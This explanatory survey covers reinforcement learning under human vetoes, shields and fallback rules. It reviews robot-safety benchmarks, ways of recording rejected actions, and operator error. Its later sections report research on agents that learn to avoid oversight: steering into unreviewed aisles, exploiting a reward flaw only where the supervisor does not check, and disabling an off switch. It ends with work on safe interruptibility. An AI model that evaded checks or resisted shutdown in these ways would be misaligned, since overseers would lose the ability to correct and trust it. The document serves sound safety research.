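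The timing of the check also matters. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents trained with a shield to agents that received one only after training. According to the paper, adding the shield late can hurt performance more, because the agent may have learned a strategy that depends on unsafe actions. A human veto added at deployment carries the same risk. The agent may never have practised getting from the fallback state to its goal.

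### A benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared fallback rules on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five versions of common learning algorithms and trained each one ten times. A formal check determined which actions were safe, so no person took part. Replacement substituted either a random permitted action or the output of a fail-safe controller. Projection substituted the nearest permitted action. Masking let the agent choose only from permitted actions.

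All the methods kept both systems safe. On the pendulum, most of them ended with nearly the same reward. On the drone, random replacement got a higher average reward over the five algorithms than projection or masking, and it changed fewer actions than projection. The table shows the drone results for three of the algorithm versions. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the brackets show how often the check changed an action.

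| Rule | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Random replacement, with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Fail-safe replacement | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Fail-safe replacement, with penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) | −0.20 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
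| Projection, with penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| No check | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |

No rule is best in every column. Masking did best with TD3 and worst of the safe methods with continuous PPO, and many of the differences between rules are smaller than the spread between test flights. For two of the three algorithms, having the check mattered much more than the choice of rule. Without it, continuous PPO and TD3 had violation rates of about 95% even after training, while discrete PPO had no violations.

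The penalty was a fixed deduction from the reward each time the check changed an action. Averaged over all five algorithms, it gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. In the grid world, by contrast, agents with penalties found worse paths. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other environments or may not work at all. The results also depended on whether the training record stored the proposed action or the executed one.

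In a study of energy management, a fail-safe controller did better than random replacement, so a ranking of these methods on one task may not hold for others. It's even less certain that a ranking obtained with a formal safety check would hold for a human veto. The formal check never approved an unsafe action, and at every step it could supply the set of permitted actions that random replacement and projection require. A human operator can't guarantee either. A fail-safe controller is easier to pair with a human veto because it doesn't need that set.

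### Stopping safely

The usual fail-safe is to stop, which can be fatal on a motorway. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend limits the view to 100 metres, that driver will hit a car stopped in the lane. A better fallback is a backup controller that slows the car, keeps it in its lane and then pulls onto the hard shoulder.

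A formal proof of safety may not cover this danger. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable collisions that others cause. The stationary car would meet that standard even if another car could hit it.

Robot arms can also fail to stop safely. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers can train such a model not to perform a forbidden task. In simulation, the researchers let an original model start a task and then switched control to a model trained this way. Some of the retrained models never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over halfway through. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the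 bottle the robot was holding.

The team's remedy, SAFI, changes the target action in each training example for the forbidden task to keeping the arm still and leaving the gripper command unchanged. The model learns these examples together with the original ones for permitted tasks. When a run switched to the forbidden task partway through, the original model completed that task in 99.7% of runs, compared with 1.3% for SAFI. The rate of drops and other physical incidents fell from 12.1% to zero. A model trained to return the arm to its home position completed the forbidden task in 11.6% of runs and had incidents in 4.1%. SAFI slightly reduced success on permitted tasks, from 99.2% to 96.9% in one set and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another.

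The team tested only tasks in which a scripted hold had already worked, which partly explains the absence of incidents. Holding still is the wrong response if the object is unstable or the robot is already pressing against something, and the robot may need to put the object down or back away instead. A system with a separate veto layer could run the scripted hold without retraining the model. SAFI is more useful where there is no such layer between the model and the motors.

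### A ladder of fallbacks

A robot that has stopped safely still has a task to finish. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a sequence of four fallbacks for when every candidate action fails an automatic safety check:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for all operating conditions.
2. Recover, by reversing to the most recent state in which at least one candidate action was permitted.
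3. Replan, with more candidates, more variety and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Call a person to control the robot remotely.

Stopping is always an option only because the check rejects, at every earlier step, any action that would leave the robot without room to brake. For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second that can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If an action would leave it at that speed with 0.8 metres of clear floor ahead, the check rejects the action even though the action itself hits nothing.

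Zhong and colleagues define the ladder as trying each step until one succeeds, but a stop that always works would then end the sequence at step 1. It makes more sense to treat the stop as making the robot safe and the other steps as getting it moving again. Reversing needs its own check, because someone may have walked behind the robot. Involving a person only at the last step is reasonable for a robot that can wait where it is. But with a human veto, the operator is already involved, so step 4 would mean asking them to take over.

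### Repeated rejection and running out of time

If the operator rejects a proposal, the agent can make another, and the designer has to decide how many proposals to allow. Time sets one limit. If a forklift will reach a robot in four seconds, the robot needs one second to back out of its path, and the operator takes 1.5 seconds per answer, there is time for two proposals. If the operator rejects both, the robot has to back away without asking.

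The rejections themselves are a reason to stop asking. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance of a hazard, and that the operator rejects 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of harmless ones. If a hazard affects either all the proposals or none, and the operator judges each one independently, the probability of a hazard rises with each rejection:

| Rejections in a row | Probability of a shared hazard |
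|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 96% |

After repeated rejections, another variation on the same route mostly gives the operator another chance to make a mistake. If operators miss 20% of hazards and each answer is independent, there is a 49% chance that they will approve at least one of three harmful proposals. In practice, earlier answers affect later ones. Someone who has seen the hazard will probably keep saying no, but someone tired of requests may say yes to end them. The risk of a mistaken approval is still a reason to limit the system to two or three proposals. The system also shouldn't resubmit a rejected action unless the situation has changed.

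Each new proposal needs review unless someone has already cleared that action for the current conditions. The ordinary flagging rule isn't enough, because if it flagged the fast crossing for its speed, it could let the half-speed crossing through without the operator's review.

The operator may also refuse every option. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always has at least one safe action as long as the environment behaves as modelled. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call this property realizability in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They show how to verify it for shields with continuous actions, such as speed and steering, even for safety rules that depend on past actions, such as a rule against going in circles. A person can reject everything, including the stop, so no such proof applies. The machine will still do something, so the design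 needs a final action that runs without approval, and the operator should know what it is.

The robot can take the same final action if the operator doesn't respond in time, although a timeout carries less information than a rejection because the operator may not have looked at the proposal. The design also has to specify what the robot does while it waits. If the robot can hold its position safely, it may not need a deadline.

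Timeouts can be routine even when no person is involved. In one version of Zhong and colleagues' system, a nearby computer ranks the robot's candidate actions, and 0.4% of decisions miss a 300-millisecond deadline. At the median decision time of 165 milliseconds, this means a miss about every 40 seconds. The robot then continues without the ranking but still runs its safety check, which takes 14 milliseconds on board. A human operator will miss deadlines far more often, so engineers should test the timeout action as thoroughly as the rest of the system.

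### Why the fallback rate belongs beside the accident rate

A robot that never moves causes few collisions, so a system can have a low accident rate and still be useless. Along with their other results, Zhong and colleagues report how often the robot used a fallback. They ran each version of their system 600 times on simulated tasks. The learned ranking in the table predicts each candidate action's progress and risk.

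| System | Tasks completed | Collisions | Robot stuck | Human interventions | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Full safety check | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, no check | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| Random choice, with full check | 31% | 7% | 22% | 29% | 12% |
| Learned ranking and full check | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

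Choosing at random has about 23 collisions for every 100 tasks completed, compared with 15 for using the learned ranking without a check. It has fewer collisions overall, but it also completes about half as many tasks.

The full check cut collisions from 18% to 4%, but the robot got stuck more often. Some collisions remained because the check covers only the hazards in its model. Zhong and colleagues also argue that a check without a ranking reduces task success, citing the drop from 54% to 53% with the simple check. That difference is well within the margin of error, and success rose slightly with the full check. The evidence is better that adding a ranking to the full check helps, since it raised success by seven points. The full check and ranking together beat ranking alone by three points, which could be chance.

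The fallback rate is also the rate at which people are exposed to the fallback's own risks. In the earlier example of 1,000 crossings, the operator vetoed 16 moves that would have caused a collision and 98 that were harmless. If every veto led to a stop, and more than about 14% of the 114 stops caused an equally bad collision, the vetoes would do more harm than good. The risk from stopping is probably far lower than that in a warehouse aisle, but engineers would have to measure it for a motorway lane.

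## How the agent learns from rejected actions

When a human vetoes the robot's proposed "go" at the crossing, the robot executes "wait" instead, and its only reward comes from waiting. The engineer has to decide what to record, because some choices teach the robot to stop proposing the rejected action and others leave it proposing that action indefinitely.

### Four ways to record a veto

Suppose the robot's estimates are 8.1 for going, 5.9 for the detour and 6 for waiting, which it has rarely tried. The operator vetoes "go" and the robot waits, for a reward of 0. The forklift passes, and the best action in the new state is worth 8.1. The Q-learning target is therefore $0 + 0.9 \times 8.1 \approx 7.3$. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.5$, an update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The table shows the estimates after one update, with a penalty of 5 where the scheme uses one.

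| What the system records | Going | Waiting | Next proposal in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, observed reward | 7.7 | 6.0 | Go |
| Proposed action, observed reward minus a penalty | 5.2 | 6.0 | Wait |
| Executed action, observed reward | 8.1 | 6.6 | Go |
| Both actions, with the penalty on the proposed one | 5.2 | 6.6 | Wait |

If the system records the proposed action without a penalty, repeated vetoes lower the estimated value of "go" to 7.3 but no further. The estimate settles there because a vetoed "go" leads to a wait, and 7.3 is the true value of waiting. This estimate is correct while the robot has a reliable operator, but without the operator, going is worth only 2.7.

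Recording the executed action teaches the robot only about waiting. The estimate for waiting can rise to 7.3 at most, so the robot will keep proposing "go" however often the operator refuses. A penalty fixes this, and it helped on average in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. Recording both actions keeps the most information, but the rejected action never happened and has no next state, so the table uses the state that followed the wait. All four schemes also assume that the robot can sense the forklift. If it can't, a penalised veto lowers the value of going at every crossing, busy or clear.

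The choice of which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy methods such as PPO learn from actions that the current policy selected. If the policy gives waiting a 1% chance and the operator imposes it every time, a record of executed actions contains a hundred times as many waits as the policy would have chosen, which biases the update. These methods work better with a record of proposed actions, with or without a penalty, where the operator is treated as part of the environment. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn from anyone's actions, as long as each action is recorded with its own reward and next state, so they can also use executed actions, or both executed and proposed actions. They can learn from proposed actions alone too, but replacing the operator then changes the environment the agent has learned.

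In *ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm has a fixed, pre-trained policy and a small network that adjusts the arm's movements using force readings from the wrist. A controller may alter the adjusted movement before the arm executes it. The method stores the adjustment the network proposed, along with the reward that followed, and treats the controller's changes as part of the environment.

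Takeovers need a further rule because the operator may earn the reward. Suppose a robot turns the wrong way, and the operator takes over for five steps and delivers the parcel for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning can credit the wrong turn with $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$. ForceRFT prevents this by stopping all reward credit at the takeover, and the network learns from the operator's corrections only by imitation. After 30 minutes of training per task, the robot inserted a plug without help in 25 of 30 attempts, against 19 for a version that learned from corrections alone. The scores were 27 and 22 for fitting a ring on a peg, and 11 and 8 for wiping a whiteboard. None of these gaps is large for 30 attempts, but the robot did better on all three tasks when it learned from rewards as well as corrections.

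### Storing corrections as demonstrations

HIL-SERL (Luo et al., 2025) treats an operator's corrections as demonstrations. It stores every executed action in one memory, copies the corrections into a second, and draws half of every training batch from each memory. If the operator corrects 5% of steps, a correction is sampled about 21 times as often as any other step. This keeps the agent's own experience from outweighing a few valuable corrections, but it also increases the effect of a bad one.

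*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds on these two memories and adds the proposal that the operator overruled. A large pre-trained model turns camera images and instructions into proposed movements for the robot. This model is frozen, and a small policy learns to adjust its proposals. A separate correction model learns how a person would change each proposal and how consistent those changes are in each dimension of movement.

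The small policy then maximises reward while staying near the predicted correction. If $a_i$ is its action in dimension $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ the predicted correction and $\sigma_i$ the predicted spread of human corrections, the method aims to keep

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_i - \hat{a}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

below a limit, which is 0.3 in the charger task described below. Suppose operators agree closely on a gripper's sideways position, with a spread of 0.5, but less on its height, with a spread of 2. With only these two dimensions, an action that is 1 unit off in height gives $\rho = 0.125$, which is allowed, while one that is 1 unit off sideways gives 2, which is far over the limit. The policy can therefore look for improvements where people differ. In recorded corrections for the charger task, the spread varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints.

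Zhao and colleagues tested BEE on plugging in a phone charger, hanging up a snack packet, aligning a cloth and, in simulation, placing a bowl. Without human help, it succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 38.8% for the original model. RLT, which overwrites the stored proposal with the correction, reached 57.5% with the same amount of robot data. On the charger task, RLT needed about three times as much data to reach 96.7%, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster.

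On the snack task, a correction model that could not see the original proposal did worse than having no correction model at all, which is a reason to keep the proposal. DAgger, an older method that only copies the operator's corrections, cut success on the charger task from 90% to 63%. HIL-SERL scored zero on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, but it had to train a policy from scratch on a few dozen attempts, which they call far too few. The result is therefore weak evidence of how HIL-SERL performs in the setting it was designed for.

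### High values for corrections, low values for vetoed actions

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023), Peng, Mo and colleagues train an agent without a task reward. They first considered rewarding human actions with 1 and overruled actions with −1, but they could not use the −1 because nobody knew which state the overruled action would have led to. With only the positive reward, the agent learned to misbehave so that people would keep taking over.

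Their solution sets the Q-values directly. For a human action $a_h$ and an overruled action $a_n$ in the same state, training minimises

$$\left(Q(s,a_h) - 1\right)^2 + \left(Q(s,a_n) + 1\right)^2$$

A reward-free version of the Q-learning update then spreads these values to other states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that leads to a state where the operator's choice is worth 1 gets a value of 0.9, and the action before it gets 0.81.

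In a driving simulator, agents trained this way completed 86% of unfamiliar routes without help. Training took 40,000 steps and involved about 77 crashes, and a person drove for about 14,600 of those steps. TD3, a standard algorithm with a hand-designed reward, completed 70% after a million steps and about 1,740 crashes. Turning off the spreading step cut success to 22%, so labels on the corrected moments alone were not enough. The team recruited only five people, all students with driving licences, and assumed that they stayed attentive and always demonstrated good actions.

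The successor, PVP4Real, adds a term that makes the policy imitate the operator directly. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used it to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot within 15 minutes, without rewards or pre-training. In simulation it needed less intervention than the original method, but there the operator was a trained policy that intervened whenever it assigned the agent's action a low enough probability.

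### Voltage control: learning from both actions

A simulator can supply the missing next state for a rejected action. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, use one to train an agent for a small electricity network. The agent switches capacitor banks on and off and sets how much power batteries supply or absorb. It has to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value while wasting little power. Each training step works as follows:

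1. The system runs the proposed action through a power-flow simulation without executing it.
2. If any predicted voltage is outside the limits, a correction rule tries both settings of a nearby capacitor bank and keeps the better one. It then adjusts the batteries, starting with reactive power, which affects voltage without delivering net energy.
3. The system executes the corrected action, or the original one if the preview found no violation.
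4. After a correction, it stores the rejected action with its simulated next state and the corrected action with its real one.

The size of a battery adjustment depends on how strongly the battery affects the voltage. Suppose the preview shows 0.94 of the nominal voltage, against a minimum of 0.95, and each extra 10 units of reactive power raises the voltage by 0.002. The rule adds 50 units to make up the 0.01 shortfall and runs the preview again. If that is not enough, it adjusts the batteries' active power and finally tries actions across the whole network.

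The rejected action gets an artificially low reward:

$$r_{\text{rej}} = \min\left\{r_{\pi} - \kappa_H - \kappa_{\text{sev}}\,c,\;\; r_H - \Delta\right\}$$

Here $r_\pi$ and $r_H$ are the rewards for the rejected and corrected actions, $\kappa_H$ is a fixed penalty, $c$ is the severity of the violation, weighted by $\kappa_{\text{sev}}$, and $\Delta$ is the minimum gap between the two rewards. Suppose the rejected action would waste less power and so earn a reward of −1, compared with −2 for the correction. With $\kappa_H = 0.5$, $\kappa_{\text{sev}} = 2$ and $c = 0.1$, the penalties lower the rejected action's reward only to −1.7, which is still higher than the correction's. Requiring a gap of $\Delta = 1$ lowers it to −3. This guarantees only that the rejected action has the lower immediate reward. Its long-term return may still be higher, because the two actions lead to different next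 states.

The method also trains the policy to imitate the corrected actions directly, and it penalizes voltage violations by an adjustable amount that grows while they persist.

In this study, a programmed rule takes the place of the human, and no person took part. Unlike a person, the rule does not tire. It also predicts the effects of actions with the same power-flow software that then simulates the network, so its forecasts have little of the error they would have on a real grid.

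Akter and Nazaripouya then turned off the corrections and tested each trained policy on 50 simulated episodes of 24 steps. The baselines included SAC, the off-policy algorithm their method builds on.

| Training method | Voltage readings outside limits | Power loss | Largest deviation from nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 11.0 kW | 7.5% |
| SAC | 0.49% | 5.0 kW | 5.8% |
| SAC with adjustable penalty | 0.41% | 5.4 kW | 6.1% |
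| Simpler correction rule, reactive power only | 0.36% | 5.6 kW | 5.7% |
| Full method | 0% | 4.4 kW | 4.9% |

The agent learned something from the corrections, since it stayed within the limits without them. But zero violations in 1,200 steps is compatible with a true violation rate of about one step in 400, and the table gives one figure per method, with no spread across training runs. The full method also differs from SAC with the adjustable penalty in several ways, including executed corrections, imitation and stored rejections. No experiment removed only the stored rejections, so their share of the improvement is unknown.

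### Inconsistent and mistaken operators

Unlike a programmed rule, people don't always intervene at the same point, which matters most for methods that learn from the timing of an intervention. In RLIF (Luo et al., 2024), the start of an intervention acts as a negative reward for the step just before it, and the correction itself doesn't need to be good. Q-learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.97$, the estimated value of an action ten steps earlier can fall by 0.74. If the operator reacts late, the full penalty may fall on a sensible attempt to recover from the mistake.

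Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how much the timing of human interventions varies. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions shifted by over ten frames, a third of a second, between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% shifted by more than 3.3 seconds.

GAINS keeps RLIF's penalty for the step before an intervention and adds a reward of 10 for success. It estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single Q-value. The robot samples several candidate actions, scores each by the average of its worse outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one action returns 10 with 80% probability and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 7. The risky action has the higher average, at 7.8, but the worst half of its outcomes averages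 only 5.6, so GAINS picks the safe one.

On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded in 94% of unassisted trials. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 44% improvement on RLIF, which they had given the same success reward. Without that reward, RLIF mainly learned to avoid interventions, and its performance collapsed. On two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached a success rate above 90% within an hour.

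These results don't isolate the effect of inconsistent timing, because the team never varied how inconsistent the operators were. In simulation, people decided when to step in, but trained policies supplied the corrections. On the two tasks where GAINS led most clearly, the team had trained those policies with GAINS. Every method received the same corrections, but those corrections may have suited GAINS best.

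Operators also veto harmless actions. At a clear crossing, going is worth 8.1 and waiting 7.3. With a penalty of 5, a mistaken veto of "go" produces a target of 2.3. If the operator wrongly vetoes more than about 14% of harmless crossings, the average target for going falls below the value of waiting, and the robot starts waiting unnecessarily. With a penalty of 20, the threshold is about 4%. Both thresholds ignore any later vetoes. False rejection rates in the experiments described earlier ranged from roughly 2% to 14%, so a large penalty could make an agent overcautious even with an ordinary operator.

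Giving uncertain feedback less weight has a drawback, even though it seems an obvious remedy. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) trained an agent to cross a 12-by-12 grid with holes. Before training, one of the researchers rated some squares as good or bad, and the system adjusted the agent's starting policy accordingly. The agent received a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. Without advice, its total reward over 10,000 attempts was 698.

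| Assigned uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

At uncertainties of 0.6 and above, the gains over no advice were no longer statistically significant. However, the adviser knew the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty artificially, so a higher value only made the system trust the same advice less. For example, a fully certain warning about a hole cuts the starting chance of stepping into it from 25% to zero, but at an uncertainty of 0.8 the chance falls only to about 22%. The steep fall in reward therefore shows how much reward the system loses by discounting correct advice. The experiment didn't test wrong advice, and it used ratings given before training rather than vetoes.

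The two kinds of operator error don't count equally. Peng and colleagues bound the discounted number of unwanted actions during training by

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\kappa$ limits how often an unwanted action gets past the operator, $\epsilon$ limits how often the operator's own action is unwanted, and $\psi$ is the share of steps on which the operator intervenes. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1%, $\epsilon$ is 5% and the operator intervenes on 20% of steps. Both errors then add 0.01 to the numerator. If interventions fall to 2% of steps, the operator's bad actions add only 0.001, while unwanted actions that slip through still add 0.01 unless they become rarer too. Methods that treat silence as approval are exposed to this error, because the agent keeps learning from a missed hazard as if the action had been acceptable.

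### Policies that depend on the veto

A policy trained under a veto may be safe only while an operator is there to reject unsafe actions. If the system records proposed actions without a penalty for rejection, "go" and "wait" end up with the same value, so the robot has no learned preference for waiting once the operator leaves. Recording only executed actions doesn't fix this, because the estimated value of going stays at 8.1.

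The veto also limits which states the agent experiences. If the operator always stops a robot at the edge of a crossing, the robot never gets stuck in the middle and has no chance to learn how to get out. The robot gets less practice at recovering the more reliably the operator stops it.

Training results can hide this dependence. In the voltage study, violations fell almost to zero during training, but Akter and Nazaripouya point out that this figure describes the actions executed after correction, so it can't show that the policy is safe on its own. The voltage study, BEE, GAINS and ForceRFT therefore tested their policies with corrections off. None of the four also tested the finished policy with corrections on, which would have shown how much the policy still relied on the veto.

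A direct test of whether the policy still relies on the operator is to run it in simulation with and without the veto, keeping the policy fixed and using the same starting states and random events. If 1,000 runs produce 2 collisions with the veto and 30 without it, the policy still relies on the operator to prevent 28. Ordinary starting states may rarely lead to danger, so some runs should begin just before the moments when operators stepped in during training. Supporting a claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 ends in a collision takes about 3,000 runs without one.

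Removing the veto may be too dangerous with a physical robot, so GAINS keeps the operator in place and counts any attempt that needed help as a failure. The accuracy of this count depends on how well the operator spots hazards. If an operator catches 60% of hazards and records 12 justified vetoes, the agent probably proposed about 20 hazardous actions.

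## Whether the agent learns to avoid being overruled

Training under a veto can leave an agent dependent on the operator. It can also teach the agent to avoid vetoes, either by proposing safer moves, as the operator hopes, or by favouring routes where nobody reviews its proposals. The outcome depends largely on the learning algorithm and on whether the reward includes a penalty for vetoed actions.

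### A model of agents whose actions change

Standard reinforcement-learning theory assumes that the action the policy selects is the one that takes effect. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process keeps the usual states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, and adds one function:

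$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without an overseer, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes "go" with probability 98%, "wait" with 1% and the detour with 1%. If the operator vetoes 80% of "go" proposals and the robot waits after each veto, it goes 19.6% of the time, waits 79.4% and takes the detour 1%.

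The function depends on the whole policy, so the model also covers an overseer who runs the policy in a simulator or inspects the network's internals before letting it act. It also covers unintended changes, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

### Two incentives

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that an agent can have to adapt to overrides. An adversarial state incentive is an incentive to steer towards states with less oversight, such as an aisle where no rule flags the robot's moves. An adversarial policy incentive is an incentive to change behaviour so that a check passes in the current state. Either incentive exists if training under different overrides would produce a different policy because adapting to them brings more reward, whether or not the agent has intentions.

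The policy's incentive to avoid being overruled is not always adversarial. If a robot learns to slow down at blind corners because operators approve slow moves, the veto is working as intended. The incentive becomes dangerous when unsafe actions can pass the check, and human reviewers in the experiments described earlier approved many harmful actions.

### Why the learning objective decides

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa use the same basic update:

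$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the executed action, and $V_{\text{next}}$ is the estimated value of the next state, $s'$. The algorithms differ only in how they calculate $V_{\text{next}}$. Direct reward maximisation doesn't need Q-values, because it tries whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward.

| Method | Rule | Overrides it accounts for |
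|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $V_{\text{next}} = \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | $V_{\text{next}} = Q(s',\hat{a}')$, with $\hat{a}'$ drawn from the policy | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | $V_{\text{next}} = Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ the action executed next | Future ones only |
| Direct maximisation | $\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \mid \pi\right]$ | All |

Suppose the operator vetoes every "go" at the crossing, so the robot always waits there. The robot estimates the value of going at 8.1 and of waiting at 7.3. One step before the crossing, it can instead turn into an aisle where nobody reviews its moves, and that turn is worth 7.0.

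Q-learning gives carrying on to the crossing a value of $0.9 \times 8.1 \approx 7.3$, as if the operator would let the robot go. The robot therefore carries on, and the operator overrules it again. Virtual Sarsa gives the same value once exploration has died away. Empirical Sarsa uses the wait that actually follows, which gives $0.9 \times 7.3 \approx 6.6$, so the robot turns into the unreviewed aisle. If it did reach the crossing, it would still propose "go", because its estimate for going is based on what happens when it really goes. Direct maximisation also ranks the unreviewed aisle above being overruled, but a policy that got "go" approved would earn 7.3, more than either.

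Langlois and Everitt prove that these patterns hold in general. The equations that Q-learning solves don't contain $P_A$, so their solution is the best policy for a world without an overseer. Virtual Sarsa also ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, which contradicts earlier researchers' suspicion that only off-policy algorithms do so.

Empirical Sarsa may also fail to settle on a policy. Suppose an overseer blocks an action only if the policy always chooses it. The action can have the highest estimated value until the policy always chooses it, and a lower value than the alternatives afterwards, so no policy is consistent with its own value estimates.

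### The oversight experiment

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built an environment with three states. In the first, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy on the simulated one. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

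The researchers trained each algorithm in 100 runs of ten million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
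| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Direct maximisation | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Empirical Sarsa came to prefer the task without oversight, which is the state incentive. Direct maximisation, implemented with an evolution strategy, found a policy that behaved well only where the supervisor checked. It needed far more training data than the others, which is one reason engineers seldom use such methods. The remaining three algorithms began with the intended behaviour because of how they broke ties between equal estimates, but training moved them away from it, even though their reward fell.

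Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are the best of these agents despite earning the least reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument when testing an agent, but in deployment it depends on the supervisor catching every attempt to exploit the flaw. An agent that ignores oversight keeps proposing the same action. If the supervisor missed 40% of these attempts, about 400 of every 1,000 would succeed.

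### The off switch and the whisky bottle

The team also used two small grid worlds from earlier research. In one, an interruption may stop the agent for good on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa came to prefer the direct path and left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and direct maximisation came to prefer disabling it. The result for virtual Sarsa is less secure, because some of its runs switched between the two strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate. (They give the number of runs as 10 in one place and 15 in another.)

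In the other grid, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace 90% of its choices. The results reversed here, with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drinking the whisky and the other two algorithms avoiding it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage that changes its later actions, because both are represented the same way mathematically.

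A designer can treat the two cases differently by choosing which action the system records for training. The results for Q-learning apply when the system records the executed action. If it records the proposed action, Q-learning treats the override like any other consequence of that action. Recording the proposed action would have kept the agent away from the whisky, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid vetoes.

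### Safe interruptibility

The work on Q-learning and Sarsa generalises a result from Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Leaving out travel time, going outside then earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors and sort, even though the operator only meant to keep it out of the rain.

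Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm safely interruptible if interruptions during learning have no lasting effect on what it learns. The agent should come to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Their modified version of Sarsa, Safe-Sarsa, uses the same update as virtual Sarsa. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

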